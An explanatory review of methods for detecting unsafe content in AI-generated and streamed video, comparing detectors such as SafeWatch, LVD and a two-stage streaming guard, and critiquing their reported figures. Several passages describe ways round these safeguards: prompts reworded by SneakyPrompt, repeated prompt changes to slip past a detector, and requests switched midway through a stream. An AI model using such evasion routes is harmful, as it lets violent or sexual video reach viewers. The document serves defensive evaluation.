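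SafeWatch's average here is also well below the 72.0% that Chen and colleagues reported. They included harmless videos within each unsafe category, so SafeWatch got credit for passing those. Nahin and colleagues put harmless videos in a separate class. The two averages measure different things, so the gap doesn't mean SafeWatch got worse.

Adding the slow stage to the probe improved detection of some harms. The share of clips classified correctly rose from 52.0% to 76.4% for misinformation and from 52.2% to 62.3% for abuse. But the share of harmless clips that the system passed fell from 87.6% to 79.5%.

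It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from reasoning about the video. When Nahin and colleagues withheld the captions and the probe's probabilities, the slow stage averaged 69.7%, less than the 73.1% for the probe alone. In one example, the model changed its verdict from safe to misinformation after receiving the probabilities, and its explanation cited them and some on-screen text. The new verdict was correct, but a human reviewer would learn little from the explanation about what was misleading in the video.

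### Why video language models miss what is on screen

*Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that five of these models usually failed to mention harmful content that people could see clearly in a video. The paper attributes these failures to the small number of frames used, the compression of each frame, and a tendency for text to outweigh visual information.

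The number of frames is limited because a language model can accept only so much input. If it uses N frames with P tokens each, plus L tokens of text, these have to fit within its limit B:

N × P + L ≤ B

InternVL2 needs 256 tokens per frame, so a 97-frame clip would take 24,832 tokens. A model with a limit of 8,192 tokens could fit at most 32 of those frames, with no room left for the policies. Larger limits help, but each extra frame still takes time to process. SafeLens uses between 2 and 20 frames per video and never more than one per second. Its slow stage can reason at length about those frames, but it can't detect harm that occurs only between them.

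Many models use fewer tokens per frame so that they can fit in more frames. One common method reduces a 14 by 14 grid of tokens to 7 by 7, a quarter as many. A large fire would still be detectable, but a small object in someone's hand might not be. SafeWatch discards tokens more selectively, keeping those most relevant to the policies, but it can still discard something important if its estimate of relevance is wrong.

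Text is a subtler problem, because video language models learn what usually goes together and can often answer a question without looking at the video. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) studied how these models answer from partial evidence. For 483 of its 661 questions, at least one of ten models answered correctly without the video, often because the question itself pointed to a common object or action. The models weren't just guessing, though, since with the video they correctly answered between 75% and 97% of the other 178 questions.

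The wording of a question can also change how much a model uses the visual input. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) found that the more strongly the text suggested an answer, the less Qwen2.5-VL-7B relied on the video. That analysis covered only one model, but *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) cites earlier work on still images that points the same way. It found that vision-language models often classify images much less accurately than their own visual components do. Some of the information needed for a correct answer reaches the model but has little effect on what it writes.

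Text can cause false alarms too. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as safety judges for requests to chatbots. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of ordinary videos paired with ordinary questions, and 59% when the team replaced the questions with harmless instructions that resembled attempts to trick a chatbot.

### Recall on unfamiliar videos

Wang and colleagues found that these judges did much worse on video than on other kinds of input. Average recall was 0.86 for text, 0.89 for images and 0.90 for audio, but only 0.42 for video alone. Even that overstates how well the judges detect unsafe video, because two models with almost perfect recall on video also flagged about half of the completely blank videos in another test. Without those two, the average is 0.31.

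Training on unsafe videos didn't solve this. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B, a safety judge trained partly on video, had an F1 of 0.97 on videos from SafeWatch's dataset, but its recall was 0.08 on the unfamiliar video-only set.

A text-to-video service shouldn't expect quite so large a drop. The unfamiliar videos came from a benchmark of harmful requests to chatbots, some of them shown as text on the screen, and recognising those is a different task from recognising a stabbing in a generated clip. But the same judge scored almost perfectly on SafeWatch's videos, and no one could have predicted from that score that it would get 0.08 on the unfamiliar ones.

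## Detecting unsafe content inside the generator, before the video is finished

A company that runs its own generator can check for unsafe content well before the video is finished, because every denoising step yields an estimate of the final video. Pang and colleagues built Latent Variable Defense (LVD) to classify these estimates and stop generation when enough of them look unsafe.

### Why an unfinished video can be classified

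LVD relies on DDIM, a common method for getting from one denoising step to the next. At each step DDIM combines the network's noise prediction, ε̂, with the current estimate of the clean latent, x̂₀, to produce a slightly less noisy latent:

xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁ − σₜ²) · ε̂ + σₜ · ε

Here ε is fresh random noise, and σₜ controls how much of it DDIM adds. Pang and colleagues set σₜ to 0, so the same starting noise and prompt always produce the same video.

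The starting noise and the prompt determine the whole video, so at every step LVD has only one possible outcome to predict. That outcome can still be hard to predict. For example, a small classifier probably couldn't detect a stabbing from pure noise.

Research on still images suggests that a classifier may be able to detect unsafe content after only the early steps of generation. According to *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025), an image largely keeps the characteristics it gets from those steps, even if the prompt changes later.

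### One verdict per step

LVD doesn't need to compute anything new to get x̂₀, since DDIM uses it anyway. It then works as follows:

1. The generator's decoder turns x̂₀ into frames, which serve as a preview of the video.
2. A classifier trained for that particular step gives a verdict, 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe.
3. After η steps, LVD adds up the verdicts and flags the clip if

s₁ + s₂ + … + s_η ≥ λη

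LVD checks the first η (eta) steps and gives a verdict on each. It flags the video if at least a fraction λ (lambda) of those verdicts are "unsafe".

Suppose η is 5 and the verdicts for a clip are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, so three are unsafe. If λ is 0.6, LVD needs 0.6 × 5 = 3 unsafe verdicts, so it flags the clip. If λ is 1, it needs all five, so the clip passes. On MagicTime's videos, the three-out-of-five rule caught 97% of unsafe clips but flagged 36% of harmless ones. The unanimous rule caught 87% of unsafe clips and flagged 5% of harmless ones.

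The classifiers are based on VideoMAE, a video network first trained to fill in hidden parts of videos. Pang and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of the 50 steps and each of their five categories, or 250 per generator. Each took less than ten minutes to train, so training all 250 takes at most about 42 hours. However, the published algorithm produces only one verdict per step and includes no rule for combining the verdicts of the five category classifiers.

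Pang and colleagues also suggest a shortcut, in which LVD flags a clip as soon as the share of unsafe verdicts so far reaches λ. Taken literally, this rule could flag a clip on the first classifier's verdict alone, because one unsafe verdict out of one is a share of 100%, which is enough for any λ. LVD would then stop 32% of MagicTime's harmless clips at the first step. Stopping when the number of unsafe verdicts reaches λη would be safer, because later verdicts can't lower the count. With η = 20 and λ = 0.6, this would take at least 12 steps.

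### Results on three generators

The team tested LVD on 203 unsafe clips from MagicTime, 297 from AnimateDiff and 307 from VideoCrafter, with an equal number of harmless clips in each case. "TNR" in the table stands for true negative rate:

| Generator | Steps checked (η) | Recall, λ = 0.6 | TNR, λ = 0.6 | Recall, λ = 1 | TNR, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagicTime | 3 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
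| | 5 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| | 10 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| | 20 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| AnimateDiff | 3 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| | 5 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| | 10 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| | 20 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| VideoCrafter | 3 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| | 5 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| | 10 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| | 20 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

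Under the unanimous rule (λ = 1), recall falls as LVD checks more steps, because one wrong "safe" verdict is enough to let a clip through. At η = 20, recall on MagicTime is 0.99 with λ = 0.6 and 0.81 with λ = 1. On VideoCrafter it drops from 0.94 to 0.66, so the unanimous rule misses about a third of the unsafe clips. But it also flags almost no harmless ones.

With λ = 0.6, the biggest improvement comes between steps 10 and 20. Of MagicTime's harmless clips, 23% received at least six unsafe verdicts in the first ten steps, but only 2% received at least twelve in the first twenty. The later verdicts must therefore be much more reliable on harmless clips. An operator who cared more about accuracy than speed might get better results by ignoring the first few steps, but the tests always counted verdicts from the first step.

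The paper's main claims combine the accuracy from one setting with the time saving from another. The accuracy figures of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.91 for the three generators come from checking 20 steps. Checking five steps reduced the time tenfold, but the best accuracy was then 0.91, 0.91 and 0.84.

The July 2024 preprint by Pang and colleagues reports the same results but describes LVD's accuracy as "nearly 100%" on all three generators, although its own table shows lower accuracy on two of them. The published version changed this to "above 0.91".

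In the main test, detection using only the first step had an accuracy of 0.81 on MagicTime and 0.85 on AnimateDiff. The preprint also describes detection on both models as perfect from the first step, but that result came from testing each category's classifiers separately, on videos the team had also used for evaluation during training.

The test sets are also larger than the described split would produce. Pang and colleagues describe holding back 20% of the unsafe videos, which would be about 190 per generator, not 297 or 307. Many clips belong to several categories, so the team may have split each category separately. Some test clips for one category could then have been training clips for another, which would make the results look better than they should.

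### Why twenty verdicts are worth less than they seem

The first classifier caught 95% of MagicTime's unsafe clips. If 20 classifiers each had a recall of 0.95 and made their mistakes independently, all of them would agree on an unsafe clip only

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36% of the time. In the test they agreed on 81%. Part of the difference could be due to later classifiers being more accurate than the first, but the results for three steps show that the mistakes also overlap.

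With η = 3, the three tested values of λ (0.3, 0.6 and 1) require at least one, at least two and all three verdicts to be unsafe. Recall on MagicTime was 0.98, 0.95 and 0.91 respectively. These add up to an average of 2.84 unsafe verdicts out of 3 per unsafe clip, so the average recall of a single step was about 0.95. If the classifiers were independent and had that average recall, all three would catch the same unsafe clip at most 85% of the time, and all three would miss about one in 7,000. In fact, all three caught 91% of the unsafe clips and all three missed 2%.

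This overlap is unsurprising because the previews from neighbouring steps look much alike and the classifiers learned from the same videos with the same labels. If a type of unsafe clip was missing from the training data, every classifier is likely to miss it, and changing λ cannot correct an error they all make.

False alarms also overlap, but less, so LVD's voting still removes most of them. This is the main reason its accuracy on MagicTime rises from 0.81 with one step to 0.99 with twenty.

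### How much time an early check saves

MagicTime takes 85 seconds to generate a clip and completes the first three steps in about 5 seconds. At that point the unanimous rule caught 91% of the unsafe clips, so a service using it would save 80 seconds on most unsafe requests but refuse one legitimate request in ten. The most accurate setting checks the clip after 20 steps, which would take 34 seconds and save 51.

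These times seem to leave out the detector. Three fiftieths of 85.4 seconds is 5.1 seconds, and the preprint's times for 5, 10 and 20 steps are also proportional to the number of steps. That leaves no time for decoding each preview and running VideoMAE on it, which a service that checked 20 steps would have to do 20 times.

Decoding previews can be slow even for still images. *FlowGuard* replaces the decoder with a much simpler formula:

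x̂ = Wz + b

Here z is the latent and x̂ is the approximate picture. The researchers chose W and b so that x̂ matched the real decoder's output as closely as possible. About 100 examples were enough to produce recognisable pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, and this stage took 0.2 seconds instead of 8.1. The pictures lack fine detail, so the method is presumably better at detecting nudity than, say, small weapons.

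Other image detectors skip decoding. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small classifier to score the estimated clean latent. Its training labels were scores from a slower system that decodes the image first. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) classifies the predicted noise instead. Either approach might reduce the computation LVD needs, since a video has many more frames to decode than an image.

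### Comparison with checking the finished clip

Pang and colleagues compared LVD with Unsafe Diffusion, an earlier detector that classifies finished images with CLIP and a small trained layer. To adapt it to video, they replaced CLIP with VideoMAE and trained it on the same number of clips as LVD. Each cell below gives recall first and the true negative rate second. For LVD, the team used whichever λ gave the best accuracy:

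| Detector | MagicTime | AnimateDiff | VideoCrafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Diffusion, finished clip | 0.98 / 0.56 | 0.95 / 0.68 | 0.95 / 0.65 |
| LVD, 1 step | 0.95 / 0.68 | 0.98 / 0.73 | 0.89 / 0.54 |
| LVD, 10 steps | 0.84 / 0.99 | 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.94 / 0.71 |
| LVD, 10 steps, with Unsafe Diffusion | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| LVD, 20 steps | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.95 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.87 |
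| LVD, 20 steps, with Unsafe Diffusion | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.92 / 0.89 |

LVD with 20 steps outperforms Unsafe Diffusion by a wide margin, mainly because it flags far fewer harmless clips. But the rebuilt Unsafe Diffusion in effect classifies the finished video once with VideoMAE, while LVD combines 20 predictions. When LVD used only the prediction from the first step, the two methods had similar accuracy: 0.81 for LVD against 0.77 for Unsafe Diffusion on MagicTime, 0.85 against 0.82 on AnimateDiff, and 0.72 against 0.80 on VideoCrafter.

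A classifier given the finished MagicTime video did slightly worse than one given the first rough preview, which is odd because the finished video contains more information. The Unsafe Diffusion version may have had a poor threshold. Its recall of 0.98 left plenty of room to flag fewer clips, but Pang and colleagues report only one setting for it, compared with three values of λ for LVD. A fairer test would have several classifiers vote on the finished clip. Until someone runs that test, the results show that combining many verdicts is better than relying on one, but they don't show whether it is better to check videos before they are finished.

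The team also combined the two detectors, weighting them equally. With 10 steps, this raised accuracy from 0.92 to 0.94 on MagicTime and from 0.83 to 0.89 on VideoCrafter. With 20 steps, it made almost no difference. The combination needs the finished video, so it loses LVD's main advantage, which was saving time.

When LVD flags a clip, a service can steer the generator away from unsafe content instead of stopping generation. Pang and colleagues used LVD to determine when to apply Safe Latent Diffusion, a method for this kind of steering. The combination removed nudity more effectively than Safe Latent Diffusion alone. The user still gets a video, although it might not be the one they asked for.

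### Reworded prompts and picture inputs

Pang and colleagues tested LVD on reworded prompts from SneakyPrompt, an algorithm that searches for wording that gets past a safety filter. They used four versions of the search and kept only the prompts that produced unsafe videos. With 20 steps, LVD caught 91% to 99% of these videos, depending on the version of the search and the generator. With three steps, it caught 78% to 91%.

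This is good evidence that LVD still works when a user has gotten past a prompt filter. It is weaker evidence that LVD works against a user who is trying to evade LVD itself, because these searches targeted other filters. A user whose request is blocked learns that LVD flagged it, and could keep changing the prompt until a version gets through.

Pang and colleagues also inserted the names of five famous people into pornographic prompts, with 50 prompts for each person. LVD caught at least 92% of the resulting videos from AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter. On MagicTime, it caught between 92% and 98% of the videos for three of the people, but only 80% and 78% for the other two, both politicians. The team doesn't explain the difference.

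LVD failed most badly when the generator started from a picture instead of a text prompt. Pang and colleagues took 200 unsafe pictures, had AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter turn them into videos, and kept 180 videos from each. They didn't retrain the classifiers. The table shows LVD's recall on AnimateDiff's videos:

| Steps checked | Text, λ = 0.6 | Picture, λ = 0.6 | Text, λ = 1 | Picture, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
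| 3 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.21 |

With 20 steps and the unanimous rule, LVD missed about 142 of the 180 unsafe videos. When the rule required only six unsafe verdicts out of 20, LVD caught 98% of the 180. Most of the videos therefore received at least six unsafe verdicts but also at least one safe verdict. A unanimous rule can't catch more unsafe videos than its weakest classifier does, and at least one of 20 classifiers is likely to misjudge a new kind of input.

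The change affected VideoCrafter less. Its recall was 0.97 with λ = 0.6, compared with 0.94 for text prompts, and 0.58 with λ = 1, compared with 0.66.

Pang and colleagues write that recall for picture inputs is over 95% with λ = 0.6 and a high η, but their table gives 0.87 for AnimateDiff at 20 steps. In the slides for their conference talk, they also claimed 95% accuracy "across various generation tasks". They tested only unsafe videos in the picture-input experiment, so they measured recall but not how often LVD flags harmless videos made from pictures.

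### Whether the method works elsewhere

Pang and colleagues describe LVD as a general defence that operators could apply to many kinds of diffusion model. The basic idea probably is general, but they tested it on only a small range of content and generators.

The evidence is weakest for political content. LVD's accuracy on it reached nearly 0.95 with 20 steps, but this was measured on a fifth of the political clips, only about 8 to 16 per generator, which is too few for a reliable figure. Half of all the test clips were unsafe, a far larger share than most services would encounter, so false alarms would outnumber correct flags much more easily in practice.

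Each set of classifiers worked on videos from the generator that supplied its training data. The picture experiment changed the type of input but kept the same generators. An operator who switched to another generator would have to produce new unsafe videos, label them and train a new set of classifiers. Checking more steps adds to this work, since checking 30 steps for five categories would require 150 classifiers.

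*FlowGuard* can reduce this work, at least for still images. It uses one classifier for all steps and generators. Only the simple decoder is specific to each generator, and fitting it requires no safety labels. The classifier was trained on pictures from five generators, beginning with clean late steps and gradually adding noisier early ones. It was then tested at step 20 of 50 on the original five generators and four unfamiliar ones.

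Its F1 scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90 on the familiar generators and from 0.74 to 0.88 on the unfamiliar ones. Recall fell to 0.66 on SDXL and 0.65 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, so it missed about a third of the unsafe pictures from each. It still performed much better than an ordinary image classifier applied to noisy previews. One such classifier, Falconsai, flagged every picture from every generator.

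LVD was also tested on older generators. AnimateDiff dates from 2023 and the other two from 2024, and all three build on versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. LVD's best results required checking 20 steps, which is impossible on the four-step generator that Cao and colleagues tested. With only four previews, an operator would have to rely on a few verdicts, and LVD did worst under those conditions.

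Newer generators such as Wan 2.1, which use the simpler recipe for mixing video and noise, would still provide previews. With t as the share of noise, the estimate of the clean latent becomes

x̂₀ = (xₜ − t · ε̂) / (1 − t)

LVD's approach should therefore work on them in principle, but researchers would have to test again how soon the previews become clear enough. This timing differed considerably among the three older generators, even though they are closely related.

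### A single check on the finished latent

Khatri and Prabhu use a simpler approach with CogVideoX, in which a single probe reads the finished latent just before decoding. This requires one classifier instead of 250, and the probe reads a clean latent instead of a rough estimate. However, the probe runs only after denoising is complete, so flagging a video doesn't save any denoising computation.

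Khatri and Prabhu built two versions of the probe. The simpler one has about 324,000 parameters. It passes the latent through three layers that detect patterns in space and time, averages the result over the whole clip, and classifies the clip as adult content or not.

The larger version has 11.3 million parameters and handles time in more detail:

1. Several layers look for patterns across short stretches of the video.
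2. The probe averages over height and width, leaving a list of 256 numbers for each point in time.
3. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, compares these lists with one another.
4. The probe averages the results over time and produces a score.

The transformer receives no information about each list's position in the sequence, so shuffling the lists would not change the average. Only the earlier layers can respond to the order of events, and only over short stretches. This hardly matters for detecting nudity, but it would be a problem for extending the probe to dangerous sequences of actions.

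| Probe | Precision | Recall | F1 | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 80.53% | 87.5% | 83.87% | 4.7 milliseconds |
| With transformer | 98.63% | 95.99% | 97.29% | 5.4 milliseconds |

The larger probe is the better choice, since it misses about 4% of adult clips instead of 12.5% and takes less than a millisecond longer. Khatri and Prabhu conclude that it is also more accurate than a detector working on decoded video, but they report no accuracy for such a detector on their dataset.

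#### What the probe was tested on

The dataset contains 11,039 ten-second clips, cut from 91 videos downloaded from adult websites and 69 from YouTube. CogVideoX didn't generate any of them from a text prompt. The 97.29% figure therefore doesn't measure how well the probe detects adult content in generated videos, which is what a video service would use it for.

The paper is inconsistent about how the researchers prepared this footage. In the training section, they describe running every clip through both CogVideoX's encoder and its diffusion model, which might have made the latents resemble those of generated videos. In the limitations section, they describe the training latents as real videos passed through the encoder, and warn that latents from the diffusion model may differ. They also say that a probe trained on videos generated from text lost little accuracy when tested on videos generated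 from pictures or other videos, but they give no figures.

The amount of stored data is also hard to explain. A ten-second latent of the size the paper describes contains about 5.2 million numbers, or roughly 10 megabytes at two bytes each. All 11,039 latents would need more than 100 gigabytes, but the paper gives the total as 1.2 gigabytes. Either that figure is wrong or the probes received much less than the full latents.

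One table lists 5,086 adult clips and 5,953 others. The rows of another table add up to the reverse, although its total row matches the first table. Someone probably swapped two column headings. The swap would barely affect how to interpret the F1 score, but it is unclear whether the test set had 508 adult clips or 595.

A more serious uncertainty is whether clips from the same video appeared in both the training and test sets. Khatri and Prabhu write that they divided the data by source video to prevent this. If so, the 1,103 test clips came from only about 16 videos, and many of the clips would look alike. But the validation and test sets each contain 10% of the clips with each label, to within two clips. Each video contributes about 70 clips on average, so dividing the data by video would be unlikely to produce such an even split without careful balancing. One would expect this split from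 dividing the individual clips at random. If that is what happened, the probe's high score may be partly due to people and rooms in the test clips that also appeared in its training data.

The choice of sources could also have made the task easier, because the harmless clips came from YouTube categories such as cooking, sports, education and news. A probe could separate many of these from pornography by their setting or camera style, without recognising sexual activity. Medical footage, breastfeeding and nude figures in art would be harder tests, and the paper reports no separate results for them.

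## Checking a video while it is being streamed

A generator that streams its video gives a detector much less time, because the viewer is already watching.

Runway's *Towards Instant Video Generation* (2026) describes how the company builds a real-time video generator. Runway retrains an ordinary model to produce frames in order, each depending on the ones before it, and then trains it to need only a few denoising steps per frame. The decoder sends pictures to the viewer as the latents arrive. Runway's *How Real-Time Video Generation Is Changing Online Interaction* (2026) adds that the video responds to what the user says and does. It lists one such product, Characters, as available in May.

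A detector that takes a minute to flag a streamed video has already let a minute of it through, whereas an ordinary clip can be held back until the check is finished. Recall doesn't measure this delay, because a stabbing scene counts as caught whether the detector stops it before the first blow or after the last.

### Onset and exposure

Cao and colleagues instead count the harmful frames that a viewer sees before the detector stops the stream, which they call exposure. For a stream of N pieces, the definition needs three quantities:

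- ν, the onset, is the first piece that contains something the viewer shouldn't see.
- τ is the piece at which the detector stops the stream. The viewer doesn't see that piece. If the detector never acts, τ is N + 1.
- hₜ is the number of harmful frames in piece t.

Exposure is then

E = Σ hₜ, summed from t = ν to t = min(τ − 1, N)

The generator in their main test produces 81 frames in seven pieces, with 9 frames in the first piece and 12 in each of the others. At 16 frames per second, the stream lasts about five seconds. Suppose an ordinary scene turns violent early in the third piece (the harmful-frame counts are invented):

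| Piece | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 9 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Harmful frames | 0 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The onset is piece 3, so a detector that stops the stream there has an exposure of 0. If it stops at piece 5, the viewer has seen the harmful frames in pieces 3 and 4, so the exposure is 8 + 12 = 20 frames, or 1.25 seconds. If it never stops the stream, the exposure is 56 frames. A detector that stops at piece 7 still counts as having caught the stream, but the viewer has already seen 44 of the 56 harmful frames.

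Stopping at piece 2 would also give an exposure of 0, as would stopping every stream at piece 1. Exposure is therefore of little use unless we also know the share of harmless streams that the detector interrupts. Exposure also weights all harmful frames equally, so half a second of mild nudity counts as much as half a second of torture.

### A cheap score and an expensive check

The most accurate video detector that Cao and colleagues tried was a video language model that read each piece before the viewer saw it. It took 322 milliseconds per piece, and on a harmless stream all of that work goes into confirming that nothing is wrong. Their guard uses a much smaller model to decide which pieces deserve the full check:

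1. When the generator finishes denoising a piece, the guard takes the network's hidden state, the numbers computed partway through the network. It averages them over the picture area, which leaves one list of 3,072 numbers for each of the piece's three latent frames.
2. A small transformer with about 2.4 million parameters turns the three lists into a score.
3. If the score is below a threshold, the generator decodes the piece and releases it at once.
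4. If the score reaches the threshold, the generator decodes the piece but holds it back while the video language model reads it. If that model judges the piece harmful, the stream stops. Otherwise the viewer gets the piece and the stream continues.

The team chose the hidden state because a simple classifier separated harmful pieces from harmless ones better with it than with the finished latent. The classifier's AUC was 0.860 on the hidden state and 0.748 on the latent, where 0.5 is chance. Khatri and Prabhu's probes use the latent, so they might work better on the hidden state.

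Running the video language model only on the pieces that the small model flags reduces computation, but it can't make the system safer than running the video language model on every piece, because a harmful piece gets through if either model misses it. A false alarm by the small model adds only about a third of a second of checking, so an operator can set its threshold much lower than if every flag ended the stream.

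### Setting the threshold from harmless streams

To set the threshold, Cao and colleagues run the guard on n harmless streams and write down the highest score that any piece of each stream receives. If the operator wants at most a share α of harmless streams to trigger a check, the threshold is the score in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting up from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 112 streams and a target of 1%, this is 113 × 0.99 = 111.87, which rounds up to 112. The threshold is simply the highest score that any of the 112 harmless streams received.

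If a new harmless stream is of the same kind as the other 112, each of the 113 is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance that the new one does is 1/113, or 0.9%, which is within the 1% target. But a stream with three times as many pieces is not of the same kind, because it has more opportunities to reach the threshold. An operator therefore can't assume that a threshold set on short streams will keep its 1% rate on long ones.

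When the team tried the 1% threshold on other harmless streams, about 4 out of 113 triggered a check (3.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.4% to 8.7%). This is consistent with the mathematics, because the 1% is an average over all the sets of 112 streams that the team might have drawn, and here one stream's score sets the threshold. Viewers would have noticed very little, because the video language model cleared every flagged piece.

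The guarantee covers only how often harmless streams trigger a check. It doesn't limit how much harmful content gets through, and it doesn't cover the paper's main results, which use a much looser threshold. The team chose that threshold so that the video language model would process about 5 frames per harmless stream. The model processed only 0.5 frames per harmless stream at the 1% target, and 4.3 even at a 20% target. The team picked each threshold on half of the streams and measured it on the other half, so the results don't come from tuning on the test data.

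### What 599 streams showed

The main comparison used one stream for each of the 599 prompts in the prompt filter's first test. Exposure is the average over the 374 unsafe ones:

| Defence | Harmful frames shown | Harmless streams stopped | Frames checked per harmless stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Frame checker, 2 frames per second | 12.10 | 0.9% | 11.0 |
| Frame checker, 16 frames per second | 9.36 | 1.3% | 80.3 |
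| Video language model, every piece | 0.91 | 1.8% | 80.1 |
| Video language model, opening piece only | 13.40 | 0.4% | 9.0 |
| Video language model, random pieces | 37.20 | 0.9% | 4.8 |
| Small model alone, stopping at every flag | 6.61 | 4.4% | 0.0 |
| Small model, then frame checker | 8.26 | 1.3% | 5.1 |
| Small model, then video language model | 2.35 | 0.4% | 5.3 |

The two-stage guard checked a fifteenth as many frames of harmless footage as the full check and let through 1.44 more harmful frames per stream, which is less than a tenth of a second of video. When allowed to check about 40 frames per harmless stream, it matched the full check's 0.91 with half the computation. The differences in the third column are too small to matter, since a single harmless stream accounts for 0.4%.

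The saving in time was smaller. The video language model ran for 0.56 seconds per stream with the guard and 1.85 seconds without it. An ordinary service should save more, because nearly two thirds of the test streams came from unsafe requests, which trigger far more checks. The guard delayed harmless streams by an average of 0.14 seconds.

Checking the same share of frames at random barely helped, because many streams are never checked. Five frames out of 81 is about 6% of the stream. If the checker picks each piece with a probability of 6%, a stream that is harmful from start to finish has about a 65% chance of never being checked.

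Random checking is also a weak baseline. Always checking the opening piece brought exposure down to 13.40 frames, because many of the streams were harmful from the start. But on streams that turned violent after an ordinary opening, this rule left 32.34 of 40.11 harmful frames, while the guard left 3.71.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the frame checker, which inspected each piece after releasing it, whereas the video language model inspected pieces before release. When the team let the frame checker hold pieces back too, its exposure at 16 frames per second fell from 9.36 to 7.27.

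A bigger problem is that the automatic labeller used to decide which frames were harmful included the same video language model as one of its five signals, so the model was evaluated partly against its own output. Cao and colleagues relabelled the streams with SafeWatch and found an exposure of 28.84 frames with no defence, 21.92 with random checks and 0.66 with the guard. When they made SafeWatch flag as readily as their own labeller, the figures rose to 61.29, 52.70 and 9.85. The ranking stayed the same each time, and also when people labelled 70 complete streams, but operators shouldn't rely much on the exact figure of 2.35.

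That figure was also somewhat lucky. The team trained the same small model three more times from different random starting points, and exposure ranged from 3.17 to 4.36 frames, so three or four frames is a more realistic expectation. They had settled on the original model before running these tests, so they didn't choose it for its score.

### Where reading order helps

Cao and colleagues trained the small model to pay attention to the order of frames. For each harmful piece z, they shuffled its latent frames to make πz and added a penalty of

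max(0, m − g(z) + g(πz))

where g is the model's score and m is a fixed margin. The penalty disappears only when the original piece outscores the shuffled one by at least m.

A model trained with the penalty scored harmful pieces above their shuffled copies 81.9% of the time, compared with 39.8% for a model trained without it. But the penalty didn't reliably reduce exposure. Models trained without it left between 2.37 and 3.36 harmful frames, and models that couldn't detect frame order left between 2.22 and 3.62. Most pieces last only three quarters of a second, so the order of frames within one piece probably carries little information.

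The choice of second stage mattered much more. Replacing the frame checker with the video language model cut exposure from 8.26 frames to 2.35. Cao and colleagues attribute the drop to the model reading the piece as a clip rather than as separate frames. This is probably part of the explanation, because on dangerous sequences of actions that began immediately, a frame checker reading every frame left 6.58 harmful frames, compared with 0.86 for the video language model.

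However, the two detectors differ in many other ways, and the widest gap between their results had little to do with the order of the frames. On streams that turned pornographic after an ordinary opening, the frame checker left 27.96 harmful frames and the video language model left none. Nudity is visible in a single frame, so much of the gain must come from the video language model being better at recognising what is in a frame.

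### What gets past the guard

The guard's performance varied a lot with the kind of harm and the way the user asked for it:

| Streams | No defence | Two-stage guard | Full check of every piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography from the start | 68.77 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Disturbing imagery from the start | 59.13 | 4.39 | 3.45 |
| Sequential action from the start | 15.69 | 3.89 | 0.86 |
| Sequential action after an ordinary opening | 12.29 | 2.68 | 0.47 |
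| Requests reworded to pass a prompt filter | 14.93 | 2.59 | 1.67 |
| Requests changed midway | 10.93 | 6.63 | 1.48 |

Sequential actions are the hardest harm category in relative terms. The guard let through about a quarter of the harmful frames when the action began immediately, compared with less than 1% for pornography. The full check did much better, so most of these misses happen because the small model doesn't flag the piece. Each of the two sequential-action rows is based on fewer than 40 streams.

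The full check also misses disturbing imagery. Among the reworded requests, 14 asked for it from the first frame. These streams showed 6.29 harmful frames on average, and the guard removed none of them. Checking every piece barely helped, so the operator would need a better second stage rather than a larger budget.

The guard also lost its advantage on the 509 requests that never name a harm. It left 3.26 harmful frames per stream, while the frame checker, running at two frames per second, left 2.08 but checked about twice as many frames. Cao and colleagues explain that most unrequested harm is visible in a single frame, and that they had trained the small model on streams where the request named the harm. They then made a new set of streams from these requests and the harmless ones, and retrained the model on about half of them. This reduced exposure on the rest from 3.89 frames to between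 2.64 and 2.81, compared with 2.03 for the full check.

The guard's failure on requests that change midway is more worrying, because much of streaming's appeal is that users can steer the video as it plays. The team changed the request at the second or third piece of 360 streams, switching to another harmless request in a third of them and to an unsafe one in the rest. After unsafe switches, the guard left 6.63 harmful frames, not far below the 9.66 left by random checking. The small model's score rose by an average of 2.44 after unsafe switches, compared with 0.14 after harmless ones, but often not by enough to reach the threshold.

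According to Cao and colleagues, the generator keeps a record of earlier pieces to maintain continuity. After the user changes the request, that record still describes the harmless opening, so the picture changes before the hidden state does. At each such change, an operator could send the next few pieces to the video language model and run the prompt filter again on the new text. Cao and colleagues test neither remedy.

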